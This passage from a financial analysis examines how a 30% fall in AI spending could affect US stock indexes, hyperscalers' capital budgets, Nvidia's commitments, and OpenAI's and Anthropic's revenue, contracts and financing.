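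The risk to a utility with one large data centre customer depends on its contract. If the customer has to pay for power capacity even when it doesn't use it, the utility is safe for as long as the customer can pay. Otherwise, the utility may have built plants and power lines for demand that never arrives, and regulators will have to decide how much of the cost its other customers should bear. Investors didn't treat utilities as AI companies in the week to 20 November. The sector fell 3.1%, but the Californian utilities PG&E and Edison International rose 4.0% and 3.4%. In any case, the sector is too small to change the count much.

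Eisman's argument is stronger for industrial companies. Schwab's *Sector Views* lists defence, energy and electricity capacity as sources of demand for them alongside AI construction. Yet from 3 August to 20 November, industrial shares fell 14.7%, almost as much as information technology, which fell 15.2%, according to *US SECTORS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026). Communication services, which includes Alphabet and Meta, fell most, by 19.7%. Healthcare and staples, the two sectors Eisman placed outside the AI trade, rose 9.2% and 8.6%, so share prices followed his division of the market fairly well over those months.

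Some companies in the technology sector don't depend on AI's success. In March, Eisman feared that AI would destroy software firms, so those firms might gain if AI disappointed. The security software companies Palo Alto Networks and Okta rose by 6.5% and 4.7% in the week to 20 November, while technology shares as a whole fell 12.2%.

### Whether AI shares and other shares fall together

Correlation measures how closely two sets of returns follow each other. It ranges from −1, when they move in exactly opposite ways, to +1, when they move exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Bianco found a slightly negative correlation between the 41 AI companies and the rest of the index over the six months to October. When AI shares did badly, other shares tended to do slightly better than usual.

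In October, for example, information technology fell 6.8%, which would have taken more than 2.5% off the index if nothing else had changed. But nine of the 11 sectors rose, as did more than 70% of the individual shares, and the index lost less than 1%. Similarly, in the first week of November, the index fell 2.7% in a technology sell-off while financial, consumer cyclical and communication services shares rose, according to Der Stieg (2026).

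Even AI shares don't always move together. Yardeni (2026) reported on 15 November that Nvidia fell 13% in the week Huang resigned, while its rivals AMD and Broadcom gained 19% and 18% as investors switched to them. But that was a problem at one company, whereas a cut in AI spending would hurt all three chip makers.

All 11 sectors fell the following week, so the rest of the market no longer provided protection. The rebound after Huang's return was just as broad. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Nvidia's shares jumped 31% and the S&P 500 rose 4.7%. Nvidia made up roughly 6% of the index by then, so its gain explains slightly less than 2 percentage points of that rise. Most of the rise therefore came from other companies. For the full week, the index gained 5.6%, and materials gained 7.9%, ahead of information technology at 7.3% (Yardeni, 2026).

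The slightly negative correlation therefore helps in an ordinary month but may fail in a crisis. Bonds may also offer less protection than they used to. On Eisman's podcast in July, Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, said that hyperscalers were issuing $700 billion of investment-grade bonds (debt that rating agencies consider fairly safe) this year. According to Webull's summary, Slok concluded that a traditional portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds now has the same AI companies in both parts. A fall in AI shares would not necessarily make these bonds default, but a saver who holds both is less diversified than the labels "shares" and "bonds" suggest.

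### What the weights mean for a fall in the index

The change in the index is the weighted average of the changes in its shares. If AI companies have a weight *w* and their shares change by *a*, while all other shares change by *r*, the index changes by *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *r*. With AI at 60%, a 30% fall in AI shares lowers the index by 18%, and a 10% fall in all other shares lowers it by another 4 percentage points.

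The table applies the formula to a 30% fall in AI shares at three weights: the ten largest companies, Bianco's list and Eisman's estimate.

| Weight of AI shares | Other shares rise 5% | Other shares are flat | Other shares fall 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −9% | −12% | −18% |
| 49% | −12% | −15% | −20% |
| 60% | −16% | −18% | −22% |

If other shares are flat, every weight in the table produces a correction but not a bear market. The lowest weight avoids a correction only if the rest of the market rises. Raising the AI weight from 40% to 60% deepens the index's fall by 6 percentage points if other shares are flat, but by only 4 if they fall by 10%. At a weight of 40%, a 10% fall in other shares also deepens the index's fall by 6 points. An investor therefore has at least as much reason to ask how other shares will react as to ask which companies count as AI.

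These results are for a 30% fall in AI share prices, not in AI spending. They don't measure how much a cut in spending would reduce profits and share prices.

The arithmetic can be checked against the week to 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell 8.6%, using the technology sector in place of a full AI list. Der Stieg reports that technology made up 36.7% of the index and fell 12.2%, which alone took about 4.5% off the index. The other sectors fell 6.6% on average and took off roughly another 4%. Some of that 4% also came from AI companies, because Alphabet, Meta and Amazon are outside the technology sector. But a version of the index that weights every company equally, and so almost ignores the giants, also fell 6.6%.

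## What a 30% fall in AI spending would be

The five largest cloud companies are on course to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026, and a 30% drop in AI spending could mean three different totals for 2027. They would spend about $560 billion if the 30% came off 2026 spending, about $910 billion if it came off the plans for 2027, and about $1.15 trillion if it came off the rate of growth. Only the first would be a fall from 2026. It is also the least likely, because spending is still rising fast and the companies have already committed to much of what they will buy next year.

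### Capital spending by company

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of the figures below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a regular tally of the four companies' spending. Microsoft's quarterly total comes from *微软最新财报出炉* (2026), by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai).

| Company | July to September 2026 | Change on a year earlier | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
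|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | +118% | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | +114% | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about +30% | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | +80% | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210bn | +84% | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

Alphabet spent $91.4 billion in 2025, according to Rallies' *Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall*, and its 2026 forecast is more than double that. Meta's forecast is about double the $70 billion to $72 billion that Newsday reported it expected to spend in 2025. Benzinga put all four companies' 2025 spending at $450 billion, so this year's increase is about 60%.

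Fitzgerald quotes Amazon as expecting to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet as expecting its spending to "increase significantly". Neither company has given a figure.

*Sara Eisen Went on Bill Maher* (Ehsan, 2026) puts the top five companies' total spending for 2026 at nearly $800 billion. The fifth company is probably Oracle, which is usually counted as the fifth hyperscaler. Subtracting the other four companies' forecasts leaves $60 billion to $80 billion, but that is only a rough guide to Oracle's spending because the totals may be calculated differently. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a FactSet estimate, also near $800 billion, that includes customer prepayments and finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases).

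Counting leases can greatly change how fast spending appears to grow. Microsoft's cash spending doubled over the year to $39.4 billion a quarter, but Fitzgerald's totals imply that its spending including finance leases rose by only about 30%. Both figures are correct, so a journalist could use them to describe either a boom or a fairly ordinary expansion.

None of the totals is for AI alone. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of its $78.7 billion in spending for the quarter. Alphabet said the "vast majority" of its spending went on technical infrastructure to support AI. Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its total on short-lived assets, mainly processors, some of which run ordinary cloud services.

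If all of the quarter's capital spending counts as AI except Amazon's spending outside AWS, AI spending was about $183 billion, or 87% of the total. The true share is probably lower. Even at 87%, a 30% cut in AI spending would reduce the companies' total capital spending by only 26% if their other spending stayed the same.

The hyperscalers are also not the only companies spending on AI. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data centre products in the quarter to 25 October, of which hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses bought the other $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. If the hyperscalers bought 30% less and everyone else bought the same amount, Nvidia's data centre sales would fall by 17%.

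However, these other buyers partly depend on the hyperscalers. Neoclouds buy Nvidia's chips and rent them out, including to big cloud companies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet said in July it was adding expensive capacity from outside providers because it didn't have enough of its own. A hyperscaler that needed less capacity would probably give up rented chips early, since they cost more and it doesn't own them.

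### Dollars, plans and growth rates

A 30% fall could mean that spending in 2027 is 30% lower than in 2026, which is the fall described in the headline about Eisman. It could also mean a shortfall, with spending 30% below what companies planned or analysts expected. Or it could mean that spending grows at a rate 30% lower than expected, such as 42% instead of 60%.

The table shows each possibility for 2027, along with the 10% at the lower end of Eisman's range. For the five companies, it uses Ehsan's figures of $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. For the four without Oracle, it uses $730 billion in 2026, the midpoint of their forecasts, and the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald considers likely in 2027.

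| What the percentage is taken from | Five companies, 10% | Five companies, 30% | Four companies, 10% | Four companies, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2026 | $720bn | $560bn | $657bn | $511bn |
| Expected spending in 2027 | $1,170bn | $910bn | $900bn | $700bn |
| Expected growth rate in 2027 | $1,250bn | $1,150bn | $973bn | $919bn |

Depending on what a 30% fall means, the five companies' spending could differ by as much as $590 billion, nearly three-quarters of what they will spend this year. Even a 30% fall in the growth rate can be calculated in two ways. Ehsan's figures imply growth of 62.5%, and subtracting 30 percentage points from that rate, instead of 30% of it, would give spending of $1.06 trillion.

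Spending can fall short of expectations and still grow. The five companies could fall 30% short of Ehsan's figure and still spend 14% more than in 2026, but if the four fell 30% short of Fitzgerald's trillion, they would spend 4% less. A 30% shortfall means an actual fall in spending only if planned growth is below about 43% (1.43 × 0.7 ≈ 1). For a 10% shortfall, the threshold is about 11%.

The likelier readings of Eisman's range are slower growth or a shortfall. At 10%, either would still leave spending well above its 2026 level on both sets of forecasts, but at 30% the outcome depends on whose plans he meant.

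Because spending has risen through 2026, an annual fall of 30% in 2027 would be even harder to reach. If the four companies repeated their July to September spending in every quarter of 2027, they would spend about $840 billion, 15% more than in 2026. To spend 30% less than in 2026, they would have to cut their quarterly total by 39%, to about $128 billion, from 1 January. If they waited until July, they would have only about $90 billion left for the second half of the year and would have to cut quarterly spending by nearly 80%.

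A 30% fall for 2027 as a whole is therefore very unlikely. Spending in the last quarter of 2027 could be 30% lower than a year earlier, but most of the effect on annual totals would come in 2028, the year Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall.

### What forecasts for 2027 already allow for

Some forecasts already include a fall of more than 30% in the growth rate of spending. If the four companies spend $1 trillion next year, their spending growth will drop from about 60% to 37%, a fall of roughly 40%. Ehsan's figures for the five companies include no slowdown, since they imply growth of more than 60% in 2027. A September headline on Yicai's site gives Morgan Stanley's forecast as $1.2 trillion, but that figure covers cloud companies around the world.

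Nvidia expects its growth to slow too. In August its finance chief, Colette Kress, forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the fiscal year that runs roughly through calendar 2027, according to INDmoney. Revenue grew 103% in the latest quarter, so the forecast implies that growth will fall by about a third. The shares still rose on the news, because analysts had expected growth of only about 45%.

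Past forecasting errors give some idea of how far AI spending could fall short of forecasts. Before Alphabet published its plans for 2026, analysts expected it to spend about $115 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026). Alphabet's current forecast is 74% higher. Analysts expected Meta to spend $97 billion, and it now plans to spend about $140 billion. A 30% error would therefore not be unusual, but an overestimate would be new. Analysts who have been too low several times may now be raising their forecasts too readily.

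Microsoft has already cut its spending forecast by about 10%. In July it lowered the forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion, and its shares rose more than 8% in after-hours trading, as 金融界's *微软破局“AI烧钱恐慌”！Q4业绩全线超预期* (2026) reports. In October it lowered the forecast by another $5 billion because outside suppliers of computing capacity were late, and the shares rose again, by 2.9%.

Strong results helped on both occasions, so the smaller budget doesn't explain the whole rise. Still, the rise counts against Eisman's claim in July that US shares would fall in a straight line if any hyperscaler cut its AI spending. He could reply that Microsoft cut only a forecast, and that its actual spending kept growing.

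It isn't clear which 12 months Microsoft's forecast covers. 金融界 says the earlier figure of $175 billion was for the fiscal year to June 2027, while Yicai describes the later figure of $170 billion as a forecast for 2026. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion from July to September and expects to spend more than $50 billion from October to December. If the forecast is for the fiscal year, Microsoft has less than $75 billion left for the first half of 2027, or about $37 billion a quarter. That is at least 25% less than it expects to spend from October to December.

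This would be an actual fall in dollar spending at Microsoft, one of the largest spenders, and the company would have planned it. But that would be a strange plan for a business whose cloud revenue is growing at 48%, and there is no such drop if the forecast is read as covering the calendar year. Microsoft may also raise its forecast again.

### From site to server

A data centre begins with a site and an agreement to supply electricity. The company that will use it then signs a lease or a construction contract and orders the equipment that takes longest to arrive. Builders put up the shell and install power and cooling, and the servers usually go in last. According to Ehsan, Amazon says it starts spending on a data centre about two years before the servers can earn money.

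A company that abandons a project before construction starts may lose only a deposit and some planning work. Ehsan notes that Equinix, which runs data centres for other companies, announces a project only after checking its power, grid connection and permits. Others announce earlier, so they may have spent little on a project they announce and then cancel. Once construction starts, stopping leaves the owner with an unfinished building that earns nothing, so most companies would rather finish the shell and wait to fill it.

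The last stage offers the most room for a quick cut because servers are also the largest expense. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure money on servers and networking equipment in the latest quarter, and the rest on data centres. If it bought 46% less equipment, it could cut the total by 30% without reducing any building work. Short-lived assets make up about three-quarters of Microsoft's total, so it would need to cut spending on them by 40%. A cut in a hyperscaler's budget could therefore mean a larger percentage cut in its spending with the companies that make chips and servers.

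Existing contracts limit how far AI spending can fall. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September. Paid evenly until the end of 2031, they would cost about $176 billion a year, more than the $140 billion that would remain after a 30% cut to this year's capital spending. The comparison is loose, since the commitments include electricity and video rights, which are not capital spending, and some run beyond 2031. Still, Alphabet could hardly cut spending by 30% in 2027 without asking some suppliers to wait.

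Suppliers might well agree to postpone deliveries. A chip maker that insists on delivering immediately when the customer wants to wait risks losing later orders, so postponement is often better for both sides than a cancellation and a lawsuit. Alphabet's commitment of $924 billion limits how much it can eventually avoid paying, but doesn't completely fix the year it pays.

Leases are harder to cancel and easier to overlook. Alphabet has signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that haven't started yet. According to Rijo, it has also agreed to back $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations on data centres and power equipment, and may have to pay if the tenants can't. In a downturn, these commitments could raise Alphabet's costs while it was trying to cut spending.

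Fitzgerald reports that Meta has agreed to put up an initial 20%, or about $8 billion, of the expected $41 billion cost of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and to lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. If more companies did this, their reported capital spending could fall while builders and chip makers stayed as busy as before. Measuring a fall in AI spending therefore requires checking lease commitments as well as capital spending.

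### Nvidia's supply commitments

Nvidia orders components and manufacturing capacity well before it delivers chips. Its supply commitments, the amount it has promised to pay for these orders, were $279 billion at the end of its second fiscal quarter, in July. Three months later they were $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. That is a 40% increase in a quarter when Nvidia's revenue grew by 20%.

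These commitments are money Nvidia owes, not a backlog of customers' orders. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so the products it sold for $115.8 billion cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years of production, or about two years if costs rose by 70%, in line with Nvidia's growth forecast.

Nvidia evidently does not expect a fall, and one would hurt it because customers could postpone orders while it still had to pay for the parts. It might negotiate delays with its suppliers, but they have also expanded to meet its demand. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* lists further commitments, including $29 billion of cloud agreements and up to $105 billion of credit support tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio.

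A cut by one customer might not show in Nvidia's sales for some time. Nvidia said in August that it was still short of supply, so it could sell a hyperscaler's unwanted chips to another waiting customer. AWS, for instance, plans to install another 2 million Nvidia processors across 2027 and 2028, according to INDmoney, and might take some sooner if they became available. Cuts would shorten the queue at first, and would reduce sales only once it was gone.

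Nvidia's revenue would therefore probably not fall until at least two quarters after a hyperscaler decided to cut spending, and later if only one or two companies cut. Orders for servers, cables and cooling equipment may fall sooner where those products are not scarce.

### Figures that would show a fall had begun

The first solid evidence about 2027 spending should come in late January and February, when the hyperscalers report results for the last quarter of 2026. Alphabet held its fourth-quarter earnings call on 4 February this year.

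| Published figure | Latest level | What would point to a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' spending forecasts for 2027 | Amazon and Alphabet expect increases | A forecast below the 2026 total |
| Four companies' quarterly capital spending | $210bn | Two or more consecutive declines |
| Alphabet's purchase commitments | $924bn | A decline without a matching rise in leases |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | $390bn | A decline while its sales are flat or falling |
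| Nvidia's revenue forecast for the next quarter | $130bn | A forecast below the quarter just ended |

The commitments are likely to fall before the spending does, because companies sign contracts before they pay. But they can also fall when business is good. If Nvidia receives and pays for a large batch of components, its outstanding commitments shrink, so a fall means little unless sales are weak too.

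A single quarter of capital spending can mislead as well. Amazon's rose 44% between the second and third quarters, so a return to its earlier level would look like a sharp cut. Year-over-year and quarter-over-quarter growth can also move in opposite directions. Figures in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) show that Alphabet's year-over-year spending growth rose from 100% in the second quarter to 114% in the third, while its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 26% to 14%. Alphabet will have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its forecast for the year, so it would be wrong to call this slowdown the start of a decline.

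Nvidia's revenue forecast also needs adjusting, because the current quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. The company expects $130 billion, 12% more than last quarter. Without the extra week, the forecast is about $121 billion, an increase of only 4%, after 20% growth in the previous quarter. A shortage of components could explain the slowdown just as well as weaker demand, and the jump in Nvidia's supply commitments suggests that the company isn't worried about demand.

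## What could make companies cut AI spending

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed most of the large contracts for AI computing power, and OpenAI's revenue has barely grown since September. This is the best evidence for Eisman's view of what could end the boom. Cloud companies still have more customers than they can serve. But a data centre begun now may not earn anything until late 2028, and much of the evidence about demand that far ahead is promises from OpenAI and Anthropic.

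### Orders from OpenAI and Anthropic

Customers have signed $1.57 trillion of contracts for AI computing, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion, Anthropic for $671.5 billion, and Microsoft, the next largest buyer, for $70.9 billion. These totals are probably somewhat too high, because they include the maximum value of contracts for "up to" a certain sum.

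Four suppliers hold most of these contracts. The Anthropic figures below are minimum payments from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Amazon's OpenAI figure is AIStockWire's $248 billion total for OpenAI and Anthropic, minus Anthropic's share.

| Supplier | Contracts with OpenAI | Contracts with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300bn | none counted |
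| Microsoft | $250bn | at least $44.9bn |
| Amazon | about $138bn | at least $110.0bn |
| Alphabet | no figure | at least $121.3bn |

Oracle depends on OpenAI most. Eisman said that OpenAI accounted for more than half of Oracle's $600 billion backlog, which is slightly too high. Insider Monkey's *Oracle (ORCL) Reports a $664 Billion Backlog* (2026) gives the September figure, and OpenAI's $300 billion is 45% of it. This hardly weakens his point, since Oracle is borrowing and building because of those orders.

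But Oracle expects only 13% of its backlog, about $86 billion, to become revenue over the next year, according to Mark (2026), in *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*. The other $578 billion depends on what customers can afford in late 2027 and beyond. If OpenAI got into trouble, Oracle's forecasts would therefore suffer well before its sales did.

The hyperscalers have far more customers to rely on. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion from July to September, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That was 11% of Microsoft's $92.3 billion revenue. This is a large share for one customer that loses money, but Microsoft could survive without OpenAI.

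Eisman also points to the five customers that account for 70% of Nvidia's receivables, or unpaid customer bills. Receivables are a rough measure of dependence, because a customer that pays slowly or takes a big delivery just before the quarter ends looks more important than it is. Nvidia also sells to manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so these five may not be the biggest users of its chips. A better measure is the hyperscalers' share of its data centre sales, which was 56% last quarter. Broadcom, which helps large customers design their own AI chips, is in a similar position. Lange reports that its AI chip revenue rose 221% to $16.7 billion, and that the company warns that it depends on a few AI customers.

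AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Under its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, Anthropic has to pay a minimum even if it leaves the computers idle, unless the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. OpenAI has made no public filing of its own, and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are undisclosed.

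A firm contract also protects the supplier less than it seems to. Anthropic pays only as the capacity is delivered, as Sean notes, so the supplier has to spend its own money first. If a customer runs out of cash, the supplier is left with a bankruptcy claim and a building full of chips, and has to find another tenant, probably while other suppliers are looking too.

### Anthropic's revenue and commitments

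Anthropic published its accounts in October and November because it was about to sell shares to the public. The table combines figures from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
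| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6bn | $17.5bn |
| Operating profit or loss | +$974m | −$567m |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

These are the accounts of a business with real customers. Its revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and the third-quarter loss was small. It would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. (The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that came from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.)

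Anthropic's growth is slowing, however, in dollars as well as in percentages. Its quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. One slower quarter doesn't prove much, and Anthropic says in its filing that it expects its growth rate to decline. The slowdown matters because of the payments the company has promised to make.

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an additional $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, bringing the total to more than $1 trillion. According to Rijo, the $895 billion is spread over about two decades. Equal payments over 20 years would be about $45 billion a year, less than Anthropic's current annualized revenue of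 $68 billion. But equal payments are unlikely because cloud contracts usually run for much less than 20 years.

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue for that quarter. Its non-cancellable computing contracts are about 40 times as large as that contracted revenue.

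So far this mismatch has worked in Anthropic's favour, because customers can increase their spending as freely as they can leave. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Lorica (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, also notes that the five largest customers' share of revenue fell from 36% to 21%, and that no customer now accounts for more than 10%. He and his guest, the investor Evangelos Simoudis, worry more that so much of the work those customers buy is coding.

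Anthropic also has about $228 billion available, more than four-fifths of the minimum it owes to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Nolan puts its liquidity at $146.6 billion at the end of September, including a credit line it could draw on, and its share offering in November raised another $81 billion. If losses stayed as small as last quarter's, Anthropic could still pay its suppliers through a year or two of weak sales. It would be in danger if sales stayed weak for longer while the capacity it had ordered kept arriving.

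### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI is the weaker of the two. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was about 20% below its own expectations, which implies it had expected about $62 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, takes these figures from a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources.

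OpenAI's revenue flattened after a strong summer, when it grew by nearly 50% in a quarter. People familiar with the company partly blame its GPT-6.2 models, released on 17 November, which several early testers disliked. But revenue had already been flat for about six weeks by then, so the models can't be the whole explanation. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that existing customers have stopped increasing what they spend. If so, they are behaving very differently from Anthropic's customers.

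OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, by Landymore's figures. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, so OpenAI's must have been about $10 billion. OpenAI therefore spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it planned in January, and another $40 billion next year.

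OpenAI has also been slow to raise more money. According to 虎嗅网, it cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. However, ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users at the start of December, and advertising revenue has grown from a rate of $2 billion a year to $3 billion. But advertising is only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, so it would have to grow enormously to make a large difference to the total.

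The comparison with Anthropic is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners in its revenue and OpenAI doesn't. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that investors who adjusted for this had put OpenAI's annual revenue rate at about $70 billion instead of $50 billion. With that adjustment, Anthropic's lead in the third quarter was closer to 20% than 70%. The adjustment doesn't explain why OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn, though, because that comparison is only with OpenAI's own earlier revenue.

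A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion "on its balance sheet". If all of that is cash, which the phrase doesn't guarantee, the money would last a little over three years at $40 billion a year. If OpenAI overshot next year's forecast by 80%, as it did this year's, it would use up $72 billion and begin 2028 with $58 billion. On these figures, OpenAI is unlikely to fail in 2027, so Eisman's "immediate recession" would come later, if at all.

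OpenAI could cause a cut in spending without failing. If its revenue were 20% below plan, it would have good reason to ask its suppliers for more time. Oracle and Microsoft might well agree, because a delay would cost them less than a default. They would then need fewer chips in 2027 and 2028 than they had planned. I think this is the most plausible way to get the kind of slowdown that journalists say Eisman warned about.

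### Cheap models and customers who switch

Figures from the autumn partly support Eisman's complaint that AI companies have no "moats". According to 虎嗅网, GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of what developers spent on calling AI models from their own software, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its release in September. Developers evidently change models within weeks when they don't like a new one.

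This is a serious problem for OpenAI but a smaller one for the companies that build data centres, because a developer who moves from GPT-6.2 to Claude still needs chips. The move hurts suppliers whose contracts are with the company that loses customers. OpenAI accounts for nearly half of Oracle's backlog, while Amazon and Microsoft have large contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Cheap models could do more damage, because they reduce the total amount customers pay. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that worried Eisman in July, is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the files and anyone with enough computers can run it. If Western prices fell to Kimi K3's level, about a fifth of their previous level, customers would have to use about five times as much AI for revenue to stay the same.

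Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how far prices could fall. It used to bring in 40 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, and Lorica reports that it now brings in $2.08. If usage and costs stayed the same, a 52% price cut would reduce that to one dollar, and a cut to a fifth of today's prices would reduce it to 42 cents, close to the earlier figure. The $2.08 figure may be too high, however. Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026 show $2.4 billion spent on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, or about $1.35 of revenue per dollar of that spending. By that measure, a price cut of only about 26% would bring revenue down to one dollar per dollar spent.

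Simoudis said in October that open-weight models had not yet had the effect he expected. In his experience, companies that want to save money usually try a smaller model from a Western developer first, and some have begun to experiment with Chinese models on their own computers. In Lorica's view, businesses were still reluctant to use the Chinese models.

They were discussing accounts that ended in June, and the next quarter's accounts show some pressure on prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so higher usage must have added about $6 billion. These price cuts are mild compared with the price war Eisman fears.

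A price war would also affect chip makers and AI developers differently. If lower prices led customers to use much more AI, demand for chips would rise even as OpenAI and Anthropic earned less from each task. But these two companies have promised to pay for the data centres. Their combined revenue last quarter was about $27 billion, or $108 billion a year, and their contracts on AIStockWire's list equal 13 years of revenue at that rate. Heavy use of cheap models would keep the chips running but might not give OpenAI the money to honour its contracts.

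### Free cash flow, share sales and debt

Nick Patience (2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum, wrote on 3 November that investors seemed more worried about how companies were paying for the build-out than about demand. Alphabet, for example, had free cash flow of minus $9.06 billion last quarter, even though it was very profitable. Profit and free cash flow can differ because accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life, whereas the cash leaves when the company pays for it.

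Alphabet is in no danger, since the $85 billion it raised by selling shares would cover a deficit of that size for more than two years. It could also have brought its free cash flow back to zero by spending 18% less, a cut in the middle of Eisman's range. So a company could make the cut he describes just to stop spending more cash than it brings in, even without a collapse in demand. Whether Alphabet will do so depends on how long its shareholders will tolerate the deficit and whether its rivals cut too, since a company that cuts alone may lose customers to the others.

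The hyperscalers can afford to wait because they have other businesses. Advertising pays for much of what Alphabet and Meta spend, and Microsoft has its software. Oracle has less to draw on, and in early November it filed to raise $20 billion by selling shares and borrowing, according to Patience. Reuters had reported in September that Oracle was using up less cash than analysts expected, as Insider Monkey noted, but Oracle still needs outside money and so has to keep its investors' confidence.

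Neoclouds need that confidence even more. A neocloud typically signs a customer first, then borrows to buy the chips and repays the loan from the rent. Its lenders must judge whether the customer can keep paying until the loan is repaid, and what the chips would sell for if it can't. When the customer is an AI company with large losses, lenders charge a higher interest rate or refuse to lend.

CoreWeave had a backlog of $132.5 billion at the end of September, according to *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026). Customers had prepaid $10 billion of that. Patience reports that investors nevertheless focused on about $35 billion of obligations. Both figures can be worrying because CoreWeave has to buy the chips before it can collect most of the rent, and a larger backlog means more chips to buy.

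Patience adds that neoclouds pay considerably more than hyperscalers to finance the same chips. In a hypothetical case where a hyperscaler borrows $10 billion at 5% and a neocloud borrows the same amount at 12%, the neocloud pays an extra $700 million a year in interest. It can pass that cost on while capacity is scarce and customers have no alternative, but once capacity is plentiful, it has to match the hyperscaler's price and cover the extra interest itself.

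Altmann, the Barclays strategist, regards the neoclouds' difficulty in borrowing as an early warning. Rijo reports that Altmann thinks investors are in a "denial phase", although 60% of those in a Barclays survey described AI financing as a problem. "Denial" seems the wrong word, because these investors may see the problem and own the shares anyway, roughly as Eisman was doing in August.

If lenders stopped lending, chip sales would fall moderately at first. A 30% cut by all of Nvidia's customers other than the hyperscalers would reduce its data centre sales by 13% if nobody else bought the spare chips, though other buyers probably would while supply is short.

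### How a circular deal works

Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a good example of circular financing in November 2025. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which would run on Nvidia's chips. The money can go round as follows:

1. Nvidia pays Anthropic for a stake in the company.
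2. Anthropic uses the money to rent computers from Microsoft.
3. Microsoft buys Nvidia chips to provide them.
4. Nvidia records the chip sale as revenue. It records its payment to Anthropic as an investment, which is not an expense.

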